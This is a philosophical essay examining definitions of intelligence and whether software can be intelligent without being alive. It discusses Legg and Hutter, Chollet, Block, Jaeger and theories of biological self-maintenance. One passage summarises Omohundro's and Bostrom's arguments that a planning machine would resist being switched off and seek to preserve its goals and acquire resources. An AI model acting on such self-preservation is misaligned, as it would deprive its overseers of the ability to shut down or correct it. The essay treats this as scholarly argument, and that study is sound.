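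In their scheme an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads. It sees the coins land and wins a dollar if it guessed right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time. With biased coins a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent's overall score is

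Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which the formula represents only by the probability of each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is an environment, represented by the probability of each observation and reward given the history so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1. The sign Σ means adding up over all of them.
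- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- Υ(π) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter include it because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a longer formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore do better on average, as it does with these weights.

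Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A performs very well in the most complex environment and poorly in the simplest, and agent B does the reverse.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | A's weighted reward | B's expected reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
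| Middling | 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| Complex | 5 | 0.03125 | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Total | | | 1.8 | 0.156 | 1.5 | 0.278 |

A collects more reward in total, but B has the higher universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, below a very basic learner that just records which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue plays superb chess but can do nothing else.

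The formula doesn't include what the agent is made of, so any two agents with the same probabilities of action get the same score, whether they run on silicon or neurons and whether or not they are alive. Legg and Hutter intended this, and they say that the agent, π, could be an algorithm or "even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".

The measure has technical faults unrelated to life. No program can compute K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the original definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Scores also depend on the choice of reference computer, because an environment that takes a short program on one computer may take a longer one on another. If a different choice swapped the complexities of the simple and complex environments in the table, A would score 0.331 and B 0.125. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter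 showed that this dependence makes the ranking of agents entirely subjective.

Legg and Hutter's treatment of reward is relevant to critics who care about organisms. An animal's body supplies its own rewards and punishments, such as the pain of touching something hot. Legg and Hutter place the reward in the environment, which they admit is a simplification. If the agent controlled the reward, a perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They also didn't want to count survival or offspring as success, because bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on earth. Their formula therefore gives the agent a reason to prefer one outcome to another, as a body does, but only as a number from outside. This is enough to measure how well an agent pursues goals, but not to determine whether those goals are its own.

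### Skill, or the speed of acquiring it

Chollet's complaint about measuring performance is that developers can buy it. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a given task without being able to cope with anything new. He defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full formula is long, but he gives the contribution of each task in outline as

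skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

averaged over the courses of training that get the system to the required skill. Priors are the useful information about the task that the system has at the start. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution has to go beyond what would have worked in training. Chollet then multiplies by how much people value the task and averages over all the tasks in question.

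Two learners might both reach a skill of 1 on the same task, so a test of skill would rate them equal. For each, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.1. If the first learner needs 0.15 units of experience, its intelligence score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.15), or 2. If the second needs 0.9 units, its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5.

Legg and Hutter's measure also takes learning into account, because it adds up rewards from the first move and an agent that learns slowly misses some of them. The main difference is that they give full credit for anything a system's makers built in, while Chollet discounts it. He also rejects their universal scale. He thinks human intellects are as specialised as human bodies, which can run marathons but could not survive on Venus, so a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks.

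Even so, Chollet's formula also leaves out the organism. His "intelligent system" consists of a string of binary digits, a procedure for producing programs and a procedure for updating itself. He says researchers could optionally account for energy and risk, which matter particularly to living things, and he thinks that using information efficiently often reduces both. For example, an animal that needed ten thousand encounters with a snake to learn to avoid it would die before it learned. But Chollet states that he doesn't try to model why a system should pursue the goal of doing well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related point that this definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals.

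Chollet put his idea into practice with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to infer the rule. AI systems have since come close to solving the whole first version. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the question of whether a high score there shows that a system has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the static grids with unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's definition may be too narrow, so that any test based on it measures a knack for one class of puzzle, while performance definitions may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

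Chollet's definition is partly about process, since it accounts for how much prior knowledge and experience a system had. It still leaves out what happened inside the system while it learned.

### The machine that had every answer ready

Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass Turing's test for an hour but, according to Block, "has the intelligence of a toaster". The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is vast but finite. Block imagines a large team picking out those in which one party always replies sensibly and recording them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge answers,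 the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. With a longer tape, it could pass a longer test.

One could object that the same is true of any machine, since people design them all. Block replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as children do even though their parents produced them. But if his tape machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Anyone who found out how the man produced such brilliant games would stop thinking him a genius.

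Legg and Hutter reply to Block that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of answers, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. Under their formula, a large enough finite table could get arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, because the weights shrink and the total reward in each environment is limited. This attitude is sensible for an engineer who wants problems solved, but as an account of what people mean by "intelligent", it is hard to reconcile with the example of the man and the two grandmasters. Chollet's definition handles the case better. Block's machine scores about zero because it starts with all the answers and has nothing left to generalise.

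*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block in defence of behaviourism, locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner workings. Nobody will ever build the machine, because it would need far more recorded conversations than the universe has atoms. Any real program that converses well must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. If it could perform as well as a person and still not be intelligent, then "intelligence" cannot mean performance alone.

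This supports process definitions, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires a living organism. Block also describes a person with a photographic memory who recites brilliant philosophical replies written by a team of philosophers. That person eats, heals and keeps warm, but the intelligence in the replies is the philosophers'. Giving the tape machine a metabolism would not make it intelligent either. Block also doesn't think that an intelligent being has to work as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with people, contribute to their journals and make enjoyable films, but whose minds work on quite different principles. Denying that they were intelligent, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism".

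Block says the tape machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing. He suggests that this richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and regrets that he can't say more. A critic could propose that it comes from the processes of life, but that would be a new claim and would need evidence beyond Block's example.

### Flying or digesting?

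Defenders of AI often compare intelligence with flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note in their standard AI textbook that engineers learned to fly when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Aeronautics doesn't aim to make machines indistinguishable from birds. An airliner has no feathers and doesn't eat, but it flies in the full sense of the word. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel add, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that flight evolved independently in different lineages, each with its own equipment, which works well in some conditions and badly in others.

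Critics prefer to compare intelligence with digestion, which requires particular chemicals and isn't performed by a computer simulation of a stomach. This comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because digestion doesn't require a living stomach. In the eighteenth century, the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani put meat into tubes of gastric juice, kept them warm, and found that the juice dissolved it. But the tube doesn't benefit from the digested meat, whereas an animal is nourished by it. For life to be essential to intelligence, intelligence would have to resemble nourishment in benefiting the creature that has it.

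Some of what people call intelligence clearly resembles flight, in that it can be judged by results. We can tell whether something flies by watching whether it stays up, and whether a proof works by checking the proof, without examining its author. Practical judgement is a harder case. Binet counted "good sense" and "initiative" as part of intelligence, and good sense about one's own life requires a life that can go well or badly. But a solicitor can show good sense about a client's affairs, and a vet about a dog's diet, so practical judgement doesn't have to serve the life of whoever exercises it. Software that gave equally good advice would have no stake of its own in the outcome, but that would be a reason to deny that the advice was intelligent only if intelligence were defined to require such a stake.

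The flight analogy has a weakness, though, because aerodynamics explains why both a swan and an airliner stay up, but no comparable theory explains why both a person and a program succeed at a task. Legg and Hutter's formula measures success but doesn't explain it. Without such a theory, a critic may suspect that some impressive program relies on intelligence that isn't its own, as Block's tape machine relies on that of its programmers. To answer that suspicion, researchers have to study how the program works and how it copes with problems its makers never saw.

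Ordinary usage can't settle the matter. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and submarines would be no different if people started saying they did. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether machines can think was about as interesting as asking whether submarines can swim. He was too dismissive, because calling something intelligent, unlike saying that it swims, tends to make people assume that it understands what it is doing and cares how things turn out.

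Carrico's complaint about a borrowed word is therefore partly right. "Intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense is not what Spencer meant, and it leaves out things that many listeners will assume it includes. But psychologists who were testing children began the change in meaning, and AI researchers published their definitions when they changed it further. A Singularitarian who consistently uses the word in the researchers' sense is not misusing it.

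### Strange, human-level or fake?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would keep the word "intelligence" for AI but add the adjective "strange". They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Human intelligence is "familiar" to humans, and an AI system can be familiar outwardly, by acting as people do, or inwardly, by working as they do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be strange in both respects because its structure and history are so different from those of people. They note that it is not a biological organism and that its goals come from its makers instead of being "autopoietic", which roughly means arising from a living system's production and upkeep of itself. Carrico would exclude a machine from the concept of intelligence because of a difference of that kind, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel would count it as the strangest intelligence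 that people have yet met.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice and still cause a neural network to mislabel it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks which make these mistakes are responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against some critics' conclusion that the network never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack intelligence. The comparison is fair, though it doesn't show how much intelligence a particular network has. Anyone who thinks that goals must originate in the system itself will also reject their definition for its use of the word "goals", regardless of the argument about mistakes.

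Other philosophers and scientists think AI already has human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued this in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and asked for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, as well as depth within them. They also called intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates".

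The philosopher Edward Feser attacked the definition within days, in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He first objects that it is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are presumably those that require intelligence, though listing the tasks would easily fix this. His more serious objection is that a definition that a clever imitation could satisfy can't show that AI is more than an imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't show that a nugget is gold and not pyrite. Feser adds that skill in mathematics or language follows from intelligence but isn't its essence, which he takes to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

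The comparison with gold would settle the question if anyone knew what corresponds, in intelligence, to gold's atomic number. Feser offers his account of concepts and reasoning, but an observer still has to decide whether a system forms concepts or only appears to, and he doesn't think behaviour can show which. He argues instead that computers, however good they become, are not really thinking, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, just as stage magicians who use sleight of hand are never doing real magic. But magic excludes ordinary physical means by definition, and thinking does not, unless one already believes that the mind is more than physical. Neurons also respond to chemicals and voltages and not to meanings. Feser can answer that objection because he holds that the human intellect is immaterial, but Carrico is a materialist and can't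 give the same answer.

Feser's objection to AI has very little to do with organisms, and his definition doesn't mention metabolism or self-repair. He allows that the remark in *Nature* about different substrates "is not wrong", but finds it unhelpful without an account of what would count as departing too far from the human case.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, and he connects the most basic feelings to how the brain keeps the body within the limits it needs to survive. Yet he defines intelligence by what a system does, not by what it is like to be that system. In his account, intelligence is roughly the ability to pursue complex goals by flexible means. He thinks people expect intelligence and consciousness to arrive together in machines mainly because they go together in humans.

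Among animals, it is a fair guess that a clever creature can also feel pain. That expectation may be behind much of the resistance to using the word "intelligence" for software, Carrico's included. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the guess may be wrong for a strange intelligence, which could be highly intelligent without being sentient.

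## What do living things do that software does not, and does intelligence depend on it?

Carrico never said which processes in a living body intelligence is supposed to need. Theoretical biologists have described the processes in living bodies much more exactly, and some argue from these descriptions that present kinds of software cannot be generally intelligent. Their biology is careful and mostly persuasive, but it is difficult to get from it to a conclusion about intelligence.

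### A flame, a river and a cell

A cup of tea cools to the temperature of the room and stays there, in a state physicists call equilibrium. A candle flame stays away from equilibrium for as long as it burns. Its heat melts wax, which rises up the wick, turns to vapour and burns, giving off more heat. The flame exists only while matter and energy flow through it. The same is true of an organism, which reaches equilibrium with its surroundings only after it dies.

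Flames also have energy flowing through them, and thermostats also keep something steady, so neither property is enough to distinguish living things. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that the distinguishing feature was autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts, and those parts do the producing. A yeast cell makes its own parts, whereas a car factory makes cars and needs somebody else to build and repair it.

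Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, thought this account was on the right lines but too vague. Maturana and Varela said that organisms are open to matter and energy yet closed in their organisation, but did not explain how the two fit together. Many cycles in nature are not alive. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and water evaporates from the lakes to form clouds, which produce rain. Each stage helps to bring about the next, so a loose definition might count the cycle as a living thing.

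Montévil and Mossio therefore distinguish processes, in which matter or energy changes, from constraints, which channel those changes. A structure C is a constraint on a process A → B, over a period of time τ, if it meets two conditions:

- over that period, the process goes differently with C than it would without C;
- the process leaves unchanged, over the same period, the features of C that make the difference.

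Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and delivering it doesn't change their shape. Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, also meet both conditions. An enzyme binds to other molecules, helps them react, and returns to its original form.

Over longer periods constraints wear out. Enzymes break down, and the cell has to make new ones using messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for a protein, and ribosomes, which assemble it. Both influence the production of the enzyme and remain intact, so they are constraints on that production, and the enzyme is itself a constraint on another process. Montévil and Mossio describe this as one constraint depending on another.

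A set of constraints has closure if each member depends directly on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. The set must also not split into two sets that each meet this condition, because those would be two systems. Suppose that C<sub>5</sub> helps to maintain C<sub>4</sub>, C<sub>4</sub> maintains C<sub>3</sub>, C<sub>3</sub> maintains C<sub>2</sub>, and C<sub>2</sub> maintains both C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>4</sub>. Then C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>3</sub> and C<sub>4</sub> form a closed set. C<sub>5</sub> is outside it because nothing in the set maintains C<sub>5</sub>, just as rabbits do nothing to maintain the bedrock under their warren. C<sub>1</sub> is outside because nothing in the set depends on it, like an abandoned burrow that now channels only rainwater.

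The water cycle does not have closure, because the slope of the land directs the river and the cycle doesn't need to produce that slope. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, acknowledge that a river digs its own bed, but point out that the cycle would continue if it didn't. A candle flame doesn't have closure either. The wick channels the wax, but the flame did not make the wick and gradually destroys it. This case is a little less clear, because hot air rising from the flame draws in fresh oxygen, and one could call that current a constraint the flame produces. Mossio and Bich report that theorists disagree about whether such simple systems constrain themselves at all. Even if the air current counts as a constraint, closure requires a set of structures that maintain one another.

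In a computer, the transistors are constraints in this sense, since they direct electric current and a calculation leaves them unchanged. But the calculations don't produce or repair the transistors. People make them in a factory, and a technician does the repairs. Montévil and Mossio note that the parts of a computer do not disintegrate when somebody takes the machine apart. A computer needs electricity to run but not to exist, so it can sit switched off in a cupboard for years.

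The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr has worked out how a cell achieves what a computer doesn't. Hofmeyr (2021), in *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell*, divides the causes at work in a cell into three classes:

- Enzymes drive the chemistry that builds large molecules from small ones, including the long chains that will become proteins.
- The internal milieu, which is the salty fluid inside the cell, makes those chains fold into working shapes. Until a chain has folded it is generally useless.
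- Transporters in the cell's membrane move substances in and out, which keeps the right salts in the fluid.

Each class needs the other two. The transporters are proteins, so enzymes helped to build their chains and the fluid then folded them. If a poison blocks the transporters, the salt balance goes wrong and new chains fold badly. The cell then has fewer working enzymes and transporters, which disturbs the fluid further. Nothing outside the cell repairs the damage. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had already argued that this kind of circular dependence is what makes something an organism. Biochemists struggled to match his abstract diagram to real molecules, and Hofmeyr designed his model so that they could.

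### Goals that come with being alive

Mossio and Bich report that the biologists Maturana and Varela regarded autopoietic systems as having no goals, and allowed talk of purposes only as an aid to research. Mossio and Bich themselves think organisms do have goals, and they compare an organism with a knife to explain why. A knife's goal is to cut, but cutting does not help the knife continue to exist. A heart pumps blood, which keeps alive the body that maintains the heart. Because what an organism does helps determine whether it continues to exist, Mossio and Bich identify its goal with the conditions of its own existence. They call this goal intrinsic, whereas the knife's goal comes from whoever made it or uses it.

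The theory has some advantages. A heart both pumps and thumps, but everyone agrees that only pumping is its function. On Mossio and Bich's account, this is because only pumping helps to maintain the organisation that maintains the heart. The theory also explains how an organism can go wrong by its own standard, since an organism has to behave in certain ways to continue existing.

But having a goal in this sense doesn't require wanting anything or having any idea of the outcome, and even an oak tree has goals. Mossio and Bich accept that an ecosystem could in principle have closure, and therefore goals. Some philosophers object that theories of this kind apply to too many things. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that these critics misunderstand how scientists use abstraction and generalisation to build theories. That may be a good defence of the theory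 as biology, but it doesn't show that closure leads to intelligence, because a pond full of organisms might have closure without being intelligent.

### Jaeger's argument

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger has made the most thorough attempt to apply these ideas to AI, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023, revised 2024). He argues that algorithms are extremely unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and that if people ever create it, it will come from a biology laboratory. He bases this argument on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

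One difference is that organisms make themselves. Jaeger says the main goal of any organism is to stay alive, a goal that nobody gave it. To stay alive, it must also act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. He calls this natural agency and says it requires no thought or intention. An algorithm may have a purpose and may even choose between tasks, but people supply its instructions, data and measure of success, so in Jaeger's view it acts at most on somebody's behalf. He thinks this is just as true of a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, although its designers specify its task very indirectly.

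Organisms also have no division between hardware and software. Computer designers keep the two as separate as they can so that one machine can run any program. DNA resembles software in that groups of three "letters" stand for particular amino acids, the units of a protein. But the enzymes that read DNA are themselves made by reading it, and they work only after the cell's fluid has folded them, a step the DNA does not encode. Jaeger concludes that organisms interact with the world much more directly than programs, which rely on sensors and motors that people supply.

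He is right about who supplies the equipment, but that does not seem to limit what anyone can do with it. Some people who were born deaf can learn to follow a conversation with a cochlear implant, even though their cells did not make it and their genes contain no plan for it.

The remaining difference Jaeger draws between organisms and software rests on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every possibility can be described exactly in advance. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and much of the difficulty is in working out what the problem is. Jaeger holds that organisms live in a large world, while an algorithm is confined to a small one that consists of its code, its data and its computer. He thinks an algorithm could not get out, because of a regress. It needs a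 definite range of possibilities to search for a solution, and setting that range requires deciding what is relevant. But deciding what is relevant is another problem that needs its own range of possibilities, and so on.

Bacteria avoid this regress, Jaeger explains, because evolution gave them mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. They don't have to work out from first principles what is relevant to them. But the regress doesn't show that programmers, or long training, couldn't settle what is relevant to a machine. Jaeger would probably answer that nothing is relevant to the machine itself, only to its makers. That answer depends entirely on his point about goals.

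Jaeger connects these differences to general intelligence using seven features of general intelligence taken from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat. He believes that only three of the seven can be formalized in a way that algorithms could use.

| Mark of general intelligence | Within reach of algorithms, according to Jaeger? | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, especially drawing inferences | Yes | It has a formal description |
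| Solving problems | Yes | It has one too, if the problem is well defined |
| Learning | In part | Only explicit, statable learning has a formal description |
| Using common sense | No | It depends on the situation of a living, social being |
| Setting and adjusting one's own goals | No | An algorithm's goals come from outside |
| Dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations | No | Everything in a small world already has a definition |
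| Creating new representations of what one knows | No | An algorithm has only one frame of reference |

Common sense, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent a problem all affect what a system can do, so researchers can test programs for them. The systems built since 2023 are the evidence on whether Jaeger was right about them. Setting one's own goals is different because it concerns where the goals came from, and two systems could do everything equally well while differing only in that. If general intelligence requires goals of one's own by definition, and only living things can have them, then software cannot be generally intelligent, whatever its abilities.

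Jaeger also uses "goal" in two senses. A bacterium has the goal of staying alive only in the sense that its activity keeps it alive, and it cannot reconsider or replace that goal. The fifth mark in the table, the ability to set and adjust goals, is much more sophisticated. Showing that all organisms have goals in the first sense doesn't show that self-maintenance gives some of them this ability.

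### Cracking coconuts on an engine block

A year earlier, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) had reached a similar conclusion in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* by considering the uses of everyday objects. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts. Nobody could list all such uses in advance or deduce one from another. For example, you can't infer from an engine block's use as a paperweight that its corners are hard enough to crack coconuts.

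Roli and colleagues use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordances" for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a particular creature. People constantly discover new ones, as when they stop a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxy rag and some duct tape. Roli and colleagues say that algorithms can't, because an algorithm works only by deduction from the categories its programmers gave it. It can combine those categories in a huge number of ways, as a child can combine Lego bricks, but it can't create new ones, as a child can make new pieces with scissors and sticky tape.

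Roli and colleagues apply this to a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block. By moving about at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no way to distinguish this useful discovery from a useless one, such as that it could push the block to the left. If the solution needed several steps, and none of them brought visible progress, they think the robot could succeed only by luck.

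The fact that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block doesn't show that a program can't find a new one. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet a simple program can produce one that no person has ever written. The robot needs to find only one use, and a human couldn't list them all either. A fixed stock of basic elements isn't necessarily a limit. English books all use the same twenty-six letters, and cells build their proteins from about twenty kinds of amino acid.

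Roli and colleagues also overstate the importance of deduction. A program that learns by trial and error follows exact rules of arithmetic, but what it learns about coconuts isn't a deduction from anything its programmers knew about them. Similarly, a chemist's new idea isn't a deduction from the laws of chemistry just because the chemist's neurons follow those laws.

Roli and colleagues' robot does face a real problem, because it is hard to search without any sign of progress. Animals face the same problem, and experience helps them. A child who has seen someone crack a nut with a stone has good reason to pay attention to hard, heavy things, and so would a robot with a similar history. Roli and colleagues reply that finding a use doesn't count as a discovery if the relevant facts were already in the robot's program. By that standard, the child who then tried the engine block wouldn't have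 discovered anything either.

Roli and colleagues answer several other objections themselves. One is that neural networks find patterns that nobody described in advance. They point out that people still choose the data and the measure of success, and that without a goal any accidental regularity would be as good as another. Another objection is that future technology might overcome these limits. They reply that they are discussing only present methods, which run on conventional computers, and that robots built from living cells might escape the limits. They take most seriously the objection that no observer could tell a sufficiently clever algorithm from a real agent, and answer that their theory explains more, including how organisms repair themselves. That is a good reason to use the theory in biology, but it doesn't identify anything the clever algorithm couldn't do.

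Roli and colleagues say that a program's inputs entirely determine its outputs, and that no action comes from "the historicity of internal organization". In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a commenter on LessWrong objects that this phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory", and that language models have gigabytes of it in the connection strengths they acquired in training. Roli and colleagues do mean more than memory, because an organism's past activity built the body that is now acting. But the commenter is right that inputs alone don't determine outputs, since two networks with different training will respond differently to the same question.

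### Does intelligence need something to lose?

Without the detail about cells and coconuts, the argument is short:

1. Living things keep themselves in existence, and present software does not.
2. Only something that keeps itself in existence has goals of its own.
3. Nothing can be generally intelligent without goals of its own.
4. So present software is not generally intelligent.

Step 1 is true, whatever one thinks about future software. Step 2 is reasonable if "goals of its own" means what Mossio and Bich mean by intrinsic goals, though it is then close to a definition. The argument therefore depends on step 3, and the biology of cells is no evidence for it.

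Jaeger's best reason for step 3 is that something has to make one fact matter more than another, and "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". But a goal given from outside can also make facts matter. Once a program has the task of winning at chess, an exposed king is more relevant than the colour of the board. People often work towards goals that others gave them, as a solicitor does for a client.

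A critic could answer that the solicitor understands the client's affairs only because the solicitor has a life outside the office. Someone organising a conference knows without being told that the guests will want lunch, partly from having been hungry. Sharing other people's needs is an excellent way to learn about them, but it isn't the only way. A midwife who has never had a child can know very well what a woman in labour needs.

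People often devote the most intelligence to goals that have little to do with staying alive. A mathematician may skip meals to finish a proof, and prisoners on hunger strike can plan their campaign with great skill. Jaeger explains most cases of organisms sacrificing themselves by the benefit to their relatives, but this doesn't explain the mathematician. He could reply that creatures would never have come to care about anything if their ancestors hadn't needed to survive. That is very plausible as history, but something can develop from a need without continuing to depend on it. People in Mesopotamia developed writing largely to keep accounts, for example, but it can also be used for novels that contain no accounts.

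Intelligence does not rise and fall with self-maintenance, although one might expect it to if it depended on self-maintenance. Oak trees maintain themselves well without being especially intelligent. A patient with kidney failure relies on a dialysis machine, which other people designed and power, to do part of the work of regulating the patient's blood, yet nobody expects the patient to become less intelligent in proportion. The dialysis example doesn't refute step 3, since the patient's cells still maintain themselves.

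*What Artificial Intelligence Is Missing* (2025) compares AI to a motorcycle and a living mind to a horse. The motorcycle is better by every measure except that it lacks the spark of life. The essay adds that a motorcycle doesn't have to be alive to be fast, so the comparison suits defenders of AI just as well as their own comparison with flight.

A weaker version of step 3 is easier to accept. An assistant who could carry out any instruction brilliantly but never asked whether the work was worth doing would lack something we value in people, which one might call wisdom or independence of mind. Singularitarians don't need machines to have this quality for their forecast, because Good's intelligence explosion would work just as well if an engineer had given the machine its goal.

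### Evolution gave organisms their goals too

People like sugar because those of their ancestors who sought out sweet food tended to leave more descendants, not because they decided to. Natural selection fixed many of our goals in this way before we were born, which is awkward for Jaeger's view that goals have to come from within.

Mossio and Bich have a good answer to this objection. Natural selection works on lineages over many generations, and only if there are already organisms that survive and reproduce. An account of an organism's goals should therefore begin with how the organism maintains itself now. If a bacterium came together by chance this morning, with no ancestors, it would still need food, and swimming towards sugar would still help it stay alive.

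But if history doesn't matter for the bacterium, it shouldn't matter for software. Jaeger's objection that an algorithm's goals "ultimately come from" a programmer is about history, so a critic who uses Mossio and Bich's answer has to drop that objection and rely only on what the system does now. The critic could still object that the program does nothing to keep itself in existence and so has nothing to lose.

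### A reason to stay switched on

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without being alive. A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is switched off, so if it can plan well enough to foresee this, it has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, even if its designers never mentioned survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that, whatever a system's ultimate goal, it will probably find it useful to continue existing, keep its goal from changing, become more capable and acquire resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any ultimate goal, which conflicts with the idea that intelligence needs survival as its foundation.

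Critics can reply that the robot's interest in survival derives from its interest in chess. If switching itself off would win the game, it would have a reason to do so. A bacterium's activity keeps it alive, and being alive serves no further goal.

In *Glamour muscles*, the robotics researchers Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) add that machines have nothing at stake. You can program a phone to beep more and more urgently as its battery runs down, but the phone loses nothing if you ignore it, because it will still work when you plug it in tomorrow. They also imagine supplying a computer with power only when it does something useful. The computer wouldn't learn to do useful things, because nothing in its organisation is directed at getting power.

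Some living things can also stop and start again, so the contrast with them is not quite as sharp as this suggests. Some bacteria form spores that stay dormant for years, and human embryos frozen for decades have been thawed and grown into healthy babies. Still, an active cell that runs out of energy soon suffers irreversible damage, unlike a phone.

So Omohundro and Bostrom haven't shown, and didn't set out to show, that a machine would have a stake in its own survival as an organism does. They describe a derived reason for action, and derived reasons can be very effective. A father who gives up smoking so that he can see his children grow up has a derived reason to stay alive, and he may plan for it far more carefully than someone who simply fears death. If a machine anticipated threats to its operation and found clever ways round them, having chess as its only ultimate goal would not make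 its plans less clever. It might affect whether switching the machine off would harm it, but that is a question about its welfare.

Beaulieu and Kriegman argue more convincingly that having something at stake could give a machine new abilities. A program that classifies images will never develop a sense of temperature on its own, even if that would improve its results, because its designers made it insensitive to everything except images. Organisms acquired senses that nobody designed. As evidence that machines might do the same, Beaulieu and Kriegman cite the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing current through it. He supplied energy for further growth only to circuits that showed some response to sound. In time the threads formed structures sensitive to vibration, though he had not designed any part of them as an ear.

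This result suggests that a machine whose body can grow may learn things that a fixed machine can't. But Pask's threads weren't alive, and Pask decided that sound was worth detecting. The new sense came from material that could change and a reward that someone else controlled. If anything, the experiment shows that a goal supplied from outside can be enough for a system to develop a new sense.

### Agency as a gift of life

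López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) share Jaeger's interest in self-producing systems, but in *A Matter of Time* they criticise the view that agency is "a primitive gift of life" that appears once matter has crossed some unclear threshold. They attribute this view to Maturana and Varela and, more recently, to Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. They say it risks becoming "descriptive vitalism" unless its supporters can explain how agency could develop gradually from simpler matter. Vitalists believed that living things contained a special life force, which named the difference between living and dead matter without explaining it.

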